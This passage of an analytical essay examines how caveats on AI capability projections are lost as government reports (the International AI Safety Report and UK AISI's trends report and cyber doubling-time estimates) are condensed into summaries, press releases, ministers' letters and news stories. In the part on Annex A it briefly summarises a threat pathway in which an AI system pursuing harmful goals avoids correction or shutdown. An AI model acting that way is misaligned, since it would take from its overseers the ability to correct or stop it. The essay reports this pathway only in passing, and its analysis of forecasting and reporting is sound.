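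It also reports that estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. It attributes these estimates to "forecasters", presumably the superforecasters, since the AI experts' median was already higher. If so, the superforecasters were sceptical partly because they doubted AI would reach that level. The conditional estimate is especially useful because officials can watch for AI completing month-long projects and treat that as a reason to expect faster progress.

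The chapter does not define the event clearly. It does not explain how forecasters were supposed to measure six years of progress, and it gives no deadline more specific than "the next few years." One possible measure is the doubling time of time horizons. If that is normally seven months, a threefold acceleration would shorten it to about 2.3 months. METR's figure in November 2026 was 3.6 months, nearly twice the normal pace, so by this measure the event had not happened but was closer than before.

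A second forecast has a clear measure, but it is unclear which problems it covers. Besides the 75% score forecast for 2030, experts gave a 50% chance that models would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027. But the supplement divides the benchmark into Olympiad-level, graduate-level and research-level problems, with no undergraduate category. GPT-5's score of about 25% was for the full set, so a reader cannot tell how far models had to improve to reach 55%.

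The Institute's other estimates receive less attention. Experts expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 in the median scenario, and the use of autonomous vehicles to remain limited. A median alone is little help to someone deciding how many power stations to build, who would also need to know whether the experts' high estimate was 9% or 20%.

### AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

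AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. The UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes the report as an accessible, evidence-based summary that would "cut through hype and misinformation". AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems.

For software tasks that take a person at least an hour, success rates rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. In cybersecurity, the length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. AISI's doubling time of roughly eight months is an upper bound, so progress was at least that fast. The text gives no lower bound, so readers cannot tell whether the true figure is seven months or three.

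AISI explains its error bars in an appendix. It usually runs each model ten times on each task and calculates the success rate for every task. It then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks:

SE = s / √n

With 40 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is about six percentage points. A bar of one standard error in each direction covers the true average about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is twice as wide. A few of the report's charts and results use other intervals, including 95% ones, so readers have to check the captions before comparing them.

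The formula also treats every task as independent. If the 40 tasks were ten groups of four nearly identical ones, they would give about as much information as ten tasks, and the standard error would double to 13 points. Kwa and colleagues reduced this problem by resampling whole families of tasks. AISI's error bars also describe only average scores, not the eight-month trend.

AISI's method could underestimate progress in several ways. AISI often did not give models as much compute or as many supporting tools as they could use. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later version was better, the chart overstates how capable the early models were and understates how fast models improved. AISI discloses all of this, though mostly in the appendix.

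Despite the report's disclaimer about forecasting, AISI says in the introduction that it is plausible the trend will lead "in the coming years" to capabilities widely recognised as artificial general intelligence. AISI gives no probability for this, and one cannot be derived from the data on particular tasks.

### From eight months to 4.7

AISI promised regular editions, but it published its most important revision in a May 2026 blog post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The post gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, which AISI had estimated internally in February. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded even that trend. AISI did not yet know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

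Outside research also found an acceleration. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research. Lyptus used METR's method and tested its tasks with ten security professionals.

| Source of results | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 8 months |
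| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR, as calculated by AISI | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months |

Part of AISI's revision probably comes from using a shorter period. The earlier chart starts in 2023, while the new estimate starts when reasoning models arrived. Lyptus Research's two figures differ by a similar amount for the same reason. AISI calls the change an acceleration, and the other results support this, but the comparison would have been clearer if AISI had also recalculated the old period with the new data.

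Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. From there, reaching an eight-hour horizon would take 39 months at the old rate, until around the end of 2028, or 23 months at the revised rate, until around the summer of 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, but the result suggests that both dates were too late.

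AISI described the uncertainty in much more detail in the blog post than in the trends report. The post's chart shows bands that contain the middle 50% and 95% of 1,000 resampled results for each model. AISI also recalculated the doubling time after leaving out one model at a time, which gave 4.1 to 5.0 months. This range shows that no single model determines the trend, but it is not a confidence interval and would not reflect an error that affects all the models, such as wrong estimates of how long the tasks take people. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

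The tests had also become too easy. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what the newest ones can do. In its simulations of attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more.

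Those simulations also showed that a model's measured ability can change without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both simulated attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, which no model had completed before. A table of results should therefore give the model's version and test date as well as its name.

### Testing models and reviewing the literature

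An organisation that runs its own tests can update a projection quickly. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, although the public did not learn of the change for another three. The International AI Safety Report has to wait for other researchers to publish, and then has to be written, reviewed and edited. Its seven-month estimate of the doubling time was already 11 months old when the 2026 edition came out.

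Running its own tests also makes it easier for AISI to keep its method constant. It can give every model the same tasks and token limit, and can explain exactly what an error bar covers. Writers who combine published studies have to work with different starting dates, definitions and success rates. These differences probably explain some of the inconsistencies in the 2026 chapter, though careful editing could have removed them.

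The International AI Safety Report is better for checking a claim or finding an opposing one, because it cites published studies and its rules require the writers to describe disagreement. The trends report does not name the models in its results and withholds details of dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. This secrecy is reasonable for tests of cyber-attacks and biology, but it means outsiders have to trust AISI's measurements. AISI also states that the report is not a comprehensive review, so readers should not expect it to set out the case for a slowdown.

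Each type of report can correct the other's weaknesses. AISI compared its cyber trend with METR's software trend and found similar doubling times, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. The International AI Safety Report could use AISI's measurements in the same way. But agreement between the two publications would be weaker evidence if both took the figure from METR.

Both could also record revisions more clearly. AISI did this well when it compared the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with its own earlier figure. AISI told readers that the new gap in cyber ability was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released from January to September 2025. A short note of this kind beside every changed projection would be enough, provided it gave the old figure, the new one and the reason. For the electricity estimate in the International AI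 Safety Report, it could read:

> The January 2025 edition projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. This edition projects 4 to 16 gigawatts. Faster growth in compute accounts for [amount] of the increase, and a change in method accounts for [amount].

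## Shortening chapters into summaries

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* condenses more than 130 pages of text into a three-page executive summary. It also has a one-page list of key developments at the front and a box of key points at the start of each section. The same projection can therefore appear four or five times, and the versions nearer the front are usually shorter. Writers are tempted to cut caveats because the sentence still makes sense without them.

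### A procedure for checking summaries

A reader or editor can look for lost caveats in five steps:

1. Choose a projection and copy out every version of it, from the front of the document to the technical supplement.
2. For each version, mark whether the probability, range, condition, limit of scope, attribution and opposing view are present, missing or changed. A success rate counts as a limit of scope.
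3. Compare the numbers, including their baselines and end dates.
4. If two versions conflict, trace both to their sources before calling either one a mistake.
5. Ask what someone who read only the shortest version would believe, and whether the full text contradicts it.

It helps to compare the summary and the chapter in both directions. Checking each claim in the summary against the chapter shows which claims became stronger, and checking the chapter against the summary shows what the writers left out.

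The fifth step is to distinguish harmless omissions from those that change the meaning. A summary has to leave out detail, but it should not lead readers to believe something false. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that in experiments, AI can persuade people as well as human writers do. The chapter specifies that many of the comparisons were with non-experts. But it also reports that AI matched experts at writing static text, so leaving out "non-expert" does not mislead readers.

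A box in the same report fails this test. It reads "Studies show that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic", but the text below it has "One study estimated", and that study dates from 2019. Someone who read only the box would think that several studies agreed on a current figure.

### "Reliably" and the 80% success rate

The table applies the second step to what the 2026 edition says about the length of software tasks. The executive summary does not mention task length, so its row shows the nearest claim, which is about the general pace of progress.

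| Level | Claim | Probability | Range | Condition | Scope | Attribution | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key developments | Agents "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks | No | No | Not needed | Partly | No | No |
| Executive summary | Progress could slow or plateau, continue or accelerate | No | Three directions | Examples of causes | General | No | No |
| Chapter's key points | Tasks of multiple days by 2030 | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
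| Chapter text | Tasks of several days by 2030 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most serious change is in the first row. The chapter reports an 80% success rate on half-hour tasks, but the summary says agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" of about that length. At an 80% success rate, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row only 33% of the time, assuming its chances on each were independent.

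Many readers would expect a reliable system to succeed at least 95% of the time. The report gives task lengths of 30 minutes at 80% success and 2.5 hours at 50%. On a success curve through those two points, the task length at 95% is about five minutes. The curve is only a rough guide at such high success rates, but the word "reliably" could easily lead a reader to overestimate the length of task the system can complete at that rate by a factor of six.

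The claim can be read more charitably because it covers only "some" tasks. An average of 80% could mean that agents succeed four times out of five on every task, or that they always succeed on four tasks out of five and always fail on the fifth. In the second case, agents would complete some tasks reliably. The next sentence in the list also includes a warning that leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. But the list omits that the half-hour figure depends on an 80% success rate and that the test tasks were well specified.

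Restoring both caveats takes no extra space. The original clause has 20 words, and so does this one:

> In coding tests, AI agents now complete about 80% of well-specified tasks that take a human programmer half an hour.

The chapter's key points keep the condition that progress continues at its current rate and limit the projection to "well-scoped" software tasks. They also warn that projections for other fields are scarce. But they leave out the success rate, so a manager could conclude that AI will be able to take over projects lasting several days without supervision. The body of the chapter says that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

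The probability and range columns contain no "yes" at any level. The chapter gave no probability or error bar for the summary writers to keep, so the chapter writers would have to add them.

### Tracing the 125-fold and 3,000-fold figures

The chapter's key points give 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030, while its text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Fivefold annual growth comes to 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, so it looks as if someone miscounted the years. But the figures could come from different forecasts, so both need tracing.

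Bengio and colleagues cite two Epoch AI publications for the larger one, and the title of one publication gives the growth rate as four to five times a year. The chapter uses only the upper end, so the range was lost before anyone summarised the chapter. At fourfold growth, five years would multiply compute by 1,024, about a third of the chapter's figure.

The box attributes the 125-fold figure to "forecasts" but gives no reference. At least three explanations fit the number:

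- It could represent three years at the current rate. From early 2026, that would end in early 2029, which does not match "by 2030". Counting only to the start of 2030 still gives four years and a 625-fold increase.
- It could represent five years of slower growth, at about 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because larger data centres take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. However, Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects exponential growth in training compute to continue until 2030.
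- It could be a cautious estimate of what is physically possible. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs of 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 125-fold growth ends near the bottom of that range and 3,000-fold growth at the top.

The third explanation is weaker than it looks. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that runs of around 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations are "likely possible" by 2030, with "substantial uncertainty" about the exact scale. From a baseline of 10<sup>26</sup>, that is a 2,000-fold increase, much closer to 3,000 than to 125. The chapter cites this analysis to support its claim that compute could keep growing at current rates without fundamental bottlenecks in chips or energy. The box makes nearly the same claim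 about hard limits but gives the smaller number.

A miscount is therefore the simplest explanation, but it is unproven. A fair reviewer would call the two figures inconsistent and ask the writers where the smaller one came from. If the smaller figure is a mistake, it understates the projection by a factor of 25, so checkers should look for understatement as well as exaggeration.

### What the 2026 executive summary kept

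The executive summary handles the general outlook much better. It includes all three possibilities for progress by 2030, which could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. It explains that bottlenecks in data or energy could cause a slowdown and that AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. It also describes the pace of improvement from here as "hard to predict". Readers of this passage are unlikely to think that the report forecasts steady progress.

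This caveat survived further shortening. An Australian government web page about the report by Bengio and colleagues repeats the range of directions in almost the same words. The original says it is "plausible that progress could" slow or plateau, while the web page says only that AI "could". The two words express much the same degree of doubt, so dropping "plausible" does no harm. The range probably survived because it is the main content of the sentence, and cutting it would have meant writing a new one.

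The executive summary leaves out the median odds of a threefold acceleration, which were 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. "Plausible" could describe 8%, 20% or 60%. Readers who see three directions without probabilities may assign each a one-third chance, well above either group's median. The writers could add both medians in half a line, as long as they explained that the figures refer to a threefold acceleration.

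The writers also left out the chapter's statement that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. This omission matters less, because a reader who knows that all three paths are plausible is unlikely to expect experts to agree.

The three directions condense the OECD's four scenarios by merging "stalls" and "slows". Both words remain, so the meaning is the same, but a reader who treats the options as equally likely will now give slower progress a probability of one third instead of one half. The loss of a caveat matters more than this merger. Hobbs and colleagues report in their executive summary that the experts they consulted had "low confidence" in their ability to predict the rate of progress, but the 2026 chapter presents the scenarios as expert-informed without mentioning this.

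### The opening summaries of the 2023 paper

Each main chapter of the UK's 2023 discussion paper begins with a short summary. In the summary of the chapter on future capabilities, the UK government wrote that recent progress "has been rapid and will likely continue". The corresponding heading in the chapter specifies that *rapid* progress is likely to continue *for several years*. The summary omits this time limit and the warning that keeping up the growth in compute and data past 2030 would probably require new approaches. It also leaves unclear whether progress will stay rapid or merely continue.

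The next sentence attributes progress to "predictable improvements in the performance" of models developed with more compute, more data and better algorithms. The chapter describes only next-word prediction and average test scores as predictable, not performance on specific real-world problems. A reader of the summary could believe that the government knew how to forecast what future models would do, which the chapter explicitly denies. The summary helps by adding that unexpected capabilities "may also emerge", but it presents them as an exception to predictable progress.

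The last sentence does better because it includes the opposing view, although it leaves out the dates and probabilities. It says that advanced general-purpose agents could arrive in the "not too distant future" but that this is "a subject of debate, especially regarding the timing".

A version of the same length as the original, 63 words, could have kept the important limits:

> Rapid AI progress is likely to continue for several years, but keeping up the pace after 2030 will probably need new approaches. More compute and data improve average performance fairly predictably, but nobody can reliably predict which new abilities will appear. In some surveys, the estimated chance of human-level AI by 2035 is above 10%, while many researchers do not expect it within twenty years.

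This matches the chapter, but it also inherits the chapter's poorly supported twenty-year figure, which no summary can correct without new research.

A clearer example of lost information is the summary of the chapter on current capabilities, which states that capabilities "have appeared faster than we expected". According to the chapter itself, progress greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains "while underperforming in other areas". The full sentence suggests that experts err in both directions, but the summary suggests that they are always too cautious, so a reader might move every forecast to an earlier date.

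### Annex A's executive summary

Annex A includes the UK probability yardstick, so readers can compare the strength of its claims directly. The executive summary sometimes uses a different term from the body.

| Subject | Executive summary | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models will become more capable | "Likely", in the short term | "Almost certain" over the next few years, if developers still have data, compute, funding and skills |
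| A few companies will build them | "Likely" | "Highly likely" in the near future |
| Open-source models will improve | "Almost certainly" | "Almost certain" |
| Artificial general intelligence | Debate over whether or when | Expert estimates from 2025 to 2070, and "never" |
| AI could pose an existential threat | Many experts see this as "highly unlikely" | Many experts see "very low likelihood" |

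For the first claim, the UK government lowered the probability from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%, and removed the condition. These changes could be consistent. If the condition had a 75% chance of holding, and models would stop improving without it, the overall probability would be 71% to 75%, which is "likely". But the annex gives no probability for the condition, and better algorithms could bring some improvement even if compute ran short. A more natural explanation is that the writers used one "likely" to cover two claims in the same sentence. Either way, the summary sounds less certain than the evidence in the body.

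The last row is more serious. "Very low likelihood" is not a yardstick term, and experts who used it might well have meant a probability below 5%, which the yardstick calls a "remote chance". The writers probably chose "highly unlikely" for the executive summary as a synonym, but on the yardstick it means 10 to 20%. An official who applied the yardstick to the summary would conclude that many experts saw up to a one-in-five chance of an existential threat.

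The next sentence of the executive summary errs in the other direction, making the threat seem harder to realise than the body does. It says that AI systems would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The body describes three possible pathways, and it lists the ability to avoid correction or shutdown as a requirement for only one, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals. In another, people voluntarily hand control of critical systems to AI and come to depend on it. The executive summary leaves out that pathway.

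The executive summary's omissions about forecasting are mostly harmless. The body of the report lists obstacles to monitoring progress, including secrecy about training data, limited evaluation tools and disagreement over how to measure progress. It also criticises quantitative forecasts and expert surveys. The summary omits all of this, but it also contains no quantitative forecasts or survey results. It leaves out the warning that people who predict imminent general intelligence often have a commercial interest in it, but it repeats none of their predictions. It keeps the one point that readers need, that experts disagree about whether general intelligence will arrive at all.

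### How to measure caveat loss

These cases show how summaries can change a claim, but not how often they do. The UK and international reports contain many other sentences, and changed ones are more interesting to write about. Counting words, as researchers did for the IPCC's summaries, would miss most of the changes. For example, replacing "almost certain" with "likely" removes only one word but can lower the probability by 40 percentage points.

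An institution could measure the rate in its own reports. It would list every projection in the body, or draw a random sample from a long report, and have two people carry out the five steps independently. It would then report the share of projections that reach the summary, the share of those whose meaning changes, and whether the changes make the claims stronger or weaker. It should also report how often the two people disagreed, because the fifth step requires judgement.

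### Rules for writing a summary

The cases suggest six rules:

- Keep a number as a number. "80%" is shorter than "reliably" and harder to misread.
- Put the condition, the success rate and the end date in the same sentence as the projection. If there is no room for them, describe the general outlook instead, as the 2026 executive summary does.
- Use only numbers that appear in the chapter with the same baseline and end date, and print the section number beside them. A writer who had to do this for the 125-fold figure would have noticed the problem.
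- Remove a caveat only together with the claim it limits. The warning about commercial interests can go if the companies' predictions go too.
- Copy probability terms exactly. If one sentence combines two claims with different probabilities, give each its own term. If the chapter uses a phrase outside the yardstick, ask its authors what range they meant.
- When the evidence points in two directions, include both. "Faster than experts predicted in many areas and slower in others" takes only a few more words than "faster than we expected".

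Someone who did not write the summary should do the check, because the writers know what they meant by "reliably" and may not notice other ways to read it. The check should come after the final edit, once any cuts to fit the layout have been made.

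## Announcing a report: press releases, speeches and news coverage

Most people who hear about a government AI report never open it. They read a news story, and the journalist who wrote it may have relied on a press release or a minister's speech. Press officers, speechwriters and editors each shorten the message further, often without having worked on the report.

### From discussion paper to headlines in October 2023

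The UK government announced its *Frontier AI* discussion paper with a press release, and Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave a speech on the subject on 26 October. *Frontier AI* said rapid progress was "likely" to continue for several years. It also said it was uncertain how long the scaling trend would last, and predicted that developers would need new approaches after 2030.

The UK Government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), has one sentence on the subject. It mentions "a range of views" about the risks of rapid progress and adds that this progress "is expected to continue to evolve in the coming years at rapid speed". The sentence mentions expert disagreement only about the risks, whereas the paper also reported disagreement about the pace of progress. It gives no probability for the expected progress and doesn't identify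 who expects it.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, was much more careful about extinction. He said that humanity could lose control of AI in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that nobody needed to lose sleep over this "right now", and that "some experts think it will never happen at all". This is consistent with Annex A of the paper, where many experts considered an existential threat very unlikely.

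Sunak was less careful about progress. He said that "Every new wave will become more advanced", with better chips and more computing power. His claim that AI would keep improving is defensible, because Annex A considered improvement almost certain as long as developers had the necessary resources. But he had just said that AI was developing at "breath taking speed", and he did not mention that condition or the limits after 2030, so listeners could easily have assumed that the speed would last. He also called the documents "our analysis", although the paper carries a notice that it is not government policy.

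Most of the headlines were about the danger. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) misstated a sentence that Sunak had quoted from a statement by AI experts. The experts said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without claiming that the risks were equally large. A small chance of extinction could deserve as much attention as a larger chance of a pandemic.

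The Independent also cut "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" from Sunak's sentence about losing control of AI, so that it began "there is even the risk". HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak* made the same cut but kept his remark about losing sleep. The Herald opened its story with a warning that AI "could soon" become superintelligent, although Sunak had given no date.

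Other coverage was closer to the speech. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* had an accurate headline and kept the phrase "most unlikely" in the text. Landi's (2023) explainer, *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, had a neutral headline and also ran in The Independent. By contrast, Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" for Sunak, although Sunak had said he did not want to be alarmist.

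The table follows five caveats from the government's announcements into two of the news stories.

| Caveat | Press release | Speech | The Independent | The Herald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about the risks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Losing control of AI is "most unlikely" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody needs to lose sleep over it now | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some experts think it will never happen | No | Yes | No | No |
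| Keeping up the pace after 2030 may need new approaches | No | No | No | No |

Journalists removed caveats about extinction, but the government had already removed the caveat about progress from the speech and the press release. A reporter who worked only from those two sources could not have known about the limits after 2030.

### Launching the International AI Safety Report

Announcements of the International AI Safety Report gave disagreement more space. *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK Government's press release for the May 2024 interim report, describes in its fourth paragraph a "lack of universal agreement" among experts about current capabilities and how they could evolve. Much further down, officials added that nobody was sure the pace could last. They left out the projection that developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times more compute by the end of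 2026.

Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* put the disagreement, a caveat in the release, in its headline and opened with a sentence that closely follows the release's fourth paragraph. The story left out the doubt about whether the pace could last, which was near the bottom of the release.

The next release, the UK Government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, came out in January 2025. Bengio had written that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the press office shortened this to "varying speeds". The shorter phrase is accurate but doesn't tell readers that extremely rapid progress was one of the possibilities. The release also doesn't mention the late results from OpenAI's o3, which Bengio had thought important enough for a signed note. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary,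 said in the release that AI's "transformative potential" was clear and that safety had to be "baked in from the outset". On the same day, Kyle (2025) sent the report to the chair of a parliamentary committee with a letter that began with economic growth and living standards.

TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* put the progress in its headline but mentioned limits on training data, chips, energy and money in the text. The government's release mentions none of these limits, so reporters sometimes restore caveats that a press office has left out.

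The Chair's office issued the release for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It reports that AI could now complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". That matches the time horizon Bengio and colleagues give for 50% success, but their list of key developments uses the half-hour horizon for 80% success. Because the release gives no success rate, a journalist who compared it with the list would find two task lengths that differ by a factor of at least four, with no explanation. The release also warns that performance is "jagged" and that systems still fail at some simple tasks.

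The 2026 release contains no projection of capabilities. The closest it comes to a forecast is a statement by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, that AI "will deliver better public services, new job opportunities" and life-changing innovations. The report describes a dispute over whether new jobs will make up for lost ones. A version carried by the Australian news agency AAP adds a statement from India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature" and pointed to "significant evidence gaps". Vaishnaw was more open about uncertainty than Narayan, but he was discussing safeguards rather than the pace of progress.

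Readers could find the outlook to 2030 elsewhere. The Australian government's web page on the report by Bengio and colleagues includes all the main possibilities and presents the uncertainty as a reason to prepare. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) begins with the report's description of AI's trajectory as "deeply uncertain" and explains that shortages of energy, data or chips could slow progress.

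| Announcement or story | What it contains about future progress |
|---|---|
| UK government release, May 2024 | "uncertainty surrounding the long-term sustainability of this pace" |
| Computer Weekly, May 2024 | Experts disagree about how capabilities "could evolve over time" |
| UK government release, January 2025 | Capabilities "could advance at varying speeds" |
| Chair's office release, February 2026 | No projection |
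| Australian government web page, 2026 | AI "could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically" |
| Computer Weekly, February 2026 | "Progress could plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically" |

None of the six contains a number, so they omit the compute and task-length projections and the forecasters' odds of a threefold acceleration. Leaving out the projections avoided distorting them, but it also meant that the public did not hear them.

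### Doubling times in ministers' announcements

The UK Government's December 2025 press release for the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that the length of "some cyber tasks" AI could complete alone was "roughly doubling every eight months". The words "some" and "roughly" are useful caveats, but the release gives no range and omits both the 50% success rate and AISI's description of eight months as an upper bound. Leaving out the upper bound made progress look slower than it may have been. AISI's own executive summary had already dropped it, so the press office may have copied the summary.

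Officials included a strong disclaimer, in the second-to-last paragraph, that the report "is not a prediction about the future" and describes controlled tests, not real-world use. Neither Narayan nor Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, quoted a doubling time in their statements. Narayan said that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the government's thinking. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives no doubling time either.

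Ministers took much less care in an open letter to business leaders in April 2026. Technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that, by AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before. They added that "the trajectory is clear", but gave no range, success rate or condition.

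AISI explained its estimate publicly the following month, and the two accounts differ in several ways.

| | Ministers' letter, April 2026 | AISI's account, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What doubles | "Frontier model capabilities" | The length of tasks in a narrow set of cyber tests |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4.7 months, from late 2024 to February 2026 |
| Success rate | None given | 80% |
| Uncertainty | None given | 4.1 to 5.0 months when any one model is left out |
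| Future | "The trajectory is clear" | "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law" |

The first row matters most. A model that can complete 32-minute cyber tasks instead of 16-minute ones is not twice as good at everything. AISI's tests cover only some of the skills a real attack requires, and AISI also wrote that its evidence does not show how these abilities will work against defended systems.

Task length would grow 5.9-fold in a year if it doubled every 4.7 months, and eightfold if it doubled every four. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Claude Mythos Preview, or someone may have rounded 4.7 down. AISI's calculation from METR's software results also comes to four months if it includes Mythos. The letter's figure may even have been closer to the current pace, since the newest models had exceeded the 4.7-month trend. But AISI could not tell whether that would last,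 so the letter should not have used the word "clear".

News stories repeated both statements. DIGIT copied the December wording almost exactly, including "some" and "roughly". In April, Computer Weekly reported that, "according to the AISI", frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months. Anyone who read that sentence alone would have thought the ministers' loose wording was AISI's.

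### Research on where exaggeration enters

Researchers at Cardiff University have studied the same chain in health news by comparing journal papers with their press releases and the resulting news stories. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues examined 462 releases from 20 leading UK universities and 668 news stories in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal paper, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

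| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The odds that a news story contained an exaggerated causal claim were 20 times higher when the press release contained one. Exaggerated press releases did not receive significantly more coverage.

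Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis with releases from 2014 and 2015 and mostly confirmed the finding. The odds ratios linking exaggeration in releases to exaggeration in news were 24 for causal claims and 27 for animal research. They found no association for advice, which is hard to code because a press officer may add sensible advice that the paper left out. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to attract coverage, so exaggeration may sometimes help a release get covered.

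Caveats also pass from press releases to news. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) combined 996 releases from universities and journals. About 15% of the relevant releases had a caveat. When a release had one, the odds of a caveat in the news were almost ten times higher. Releases with caveats did not get less coverage than those without.

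These studies show associations, which might arise because a careful scientist influences both the release and the journalist. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 releases from nine press offices. For some releases, they proposed headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they proposed an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The rest received both proposals or neither.

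When the groups were compared as randomised, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence if the researchers had proposed better wording, and 52% if they had not. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories in the first group and 10% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Both effects were probably diluted, because press offices rejected about 40% of the proposals and many releases in the comparison group were already cautious. When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they contained, the figures were 60% against 32% for headlines and 20% against 0% for statements about cause and effect. This comparison is not randomised, so other differences between the releases may explain part of the gap. Caution did not significantly reduce coverage in either comparison.

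Even on the more favourable figures, four out of five stories left out a caveat that was in the release, so Sunak's experience was typical.

The mechanism probably applies to government announcements, because DIGIT and Computer Weekly also reused official wording. The effect sizes from the Cardiff studies should not be applied to them, because those studies dealt with health claims, not projections, and a university has to compete for attention that a prime minister gets automatically. A minister has less need to exaggerate for coverage but may have political reasons to do so. Major AI reports also attract specialist reporters who read the reports themselves, which is how "deeply uncertain" reached the news in 2026 without being in the press release.

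Press offices can improve, as Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found in a follow-up study, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. No one has published a comparable count for government releases on AI.

### Short speeches and unlikely risks

A speech cannot include every caveat in a long report, and leaders do not have to wait until a disaster is likely before acting. Sunak argued for acting early because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" however unlikely the risks were, and because many of the companies building the technology were warning about them. This reasoning is sound when the burden of precautions is small compared with the possible loss.

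The argument for acting on a severe but unlikely risk depends on telling people that it is unlikely. Listeners then know that the government is acting because the harm would be severe, and they will not treat a few quiet years as proof of a false alarm. Sunak explained this in a short passage, which weakens the excuse that speeches have no room for caveats. An eight-word sentence, "Nobody knows how long this pace will last," would have added a similar caveat about AI progress.

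Kendall and Jarvis had a different defence available. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get the basics right and sign up for free warnings. These steps make sense whether task lengths double every four months or every eight, so the error probably led few companies to make a bad decision. It also means that the letter did not need the number. Once ministers print a doubling time, a company may use it to plan something much more expensive. An accurate version would have been 15 words longer than the original sentence:

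> On AISI's cyber tests, the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024, and nobody knows how long this will continue.

### Checks before publication

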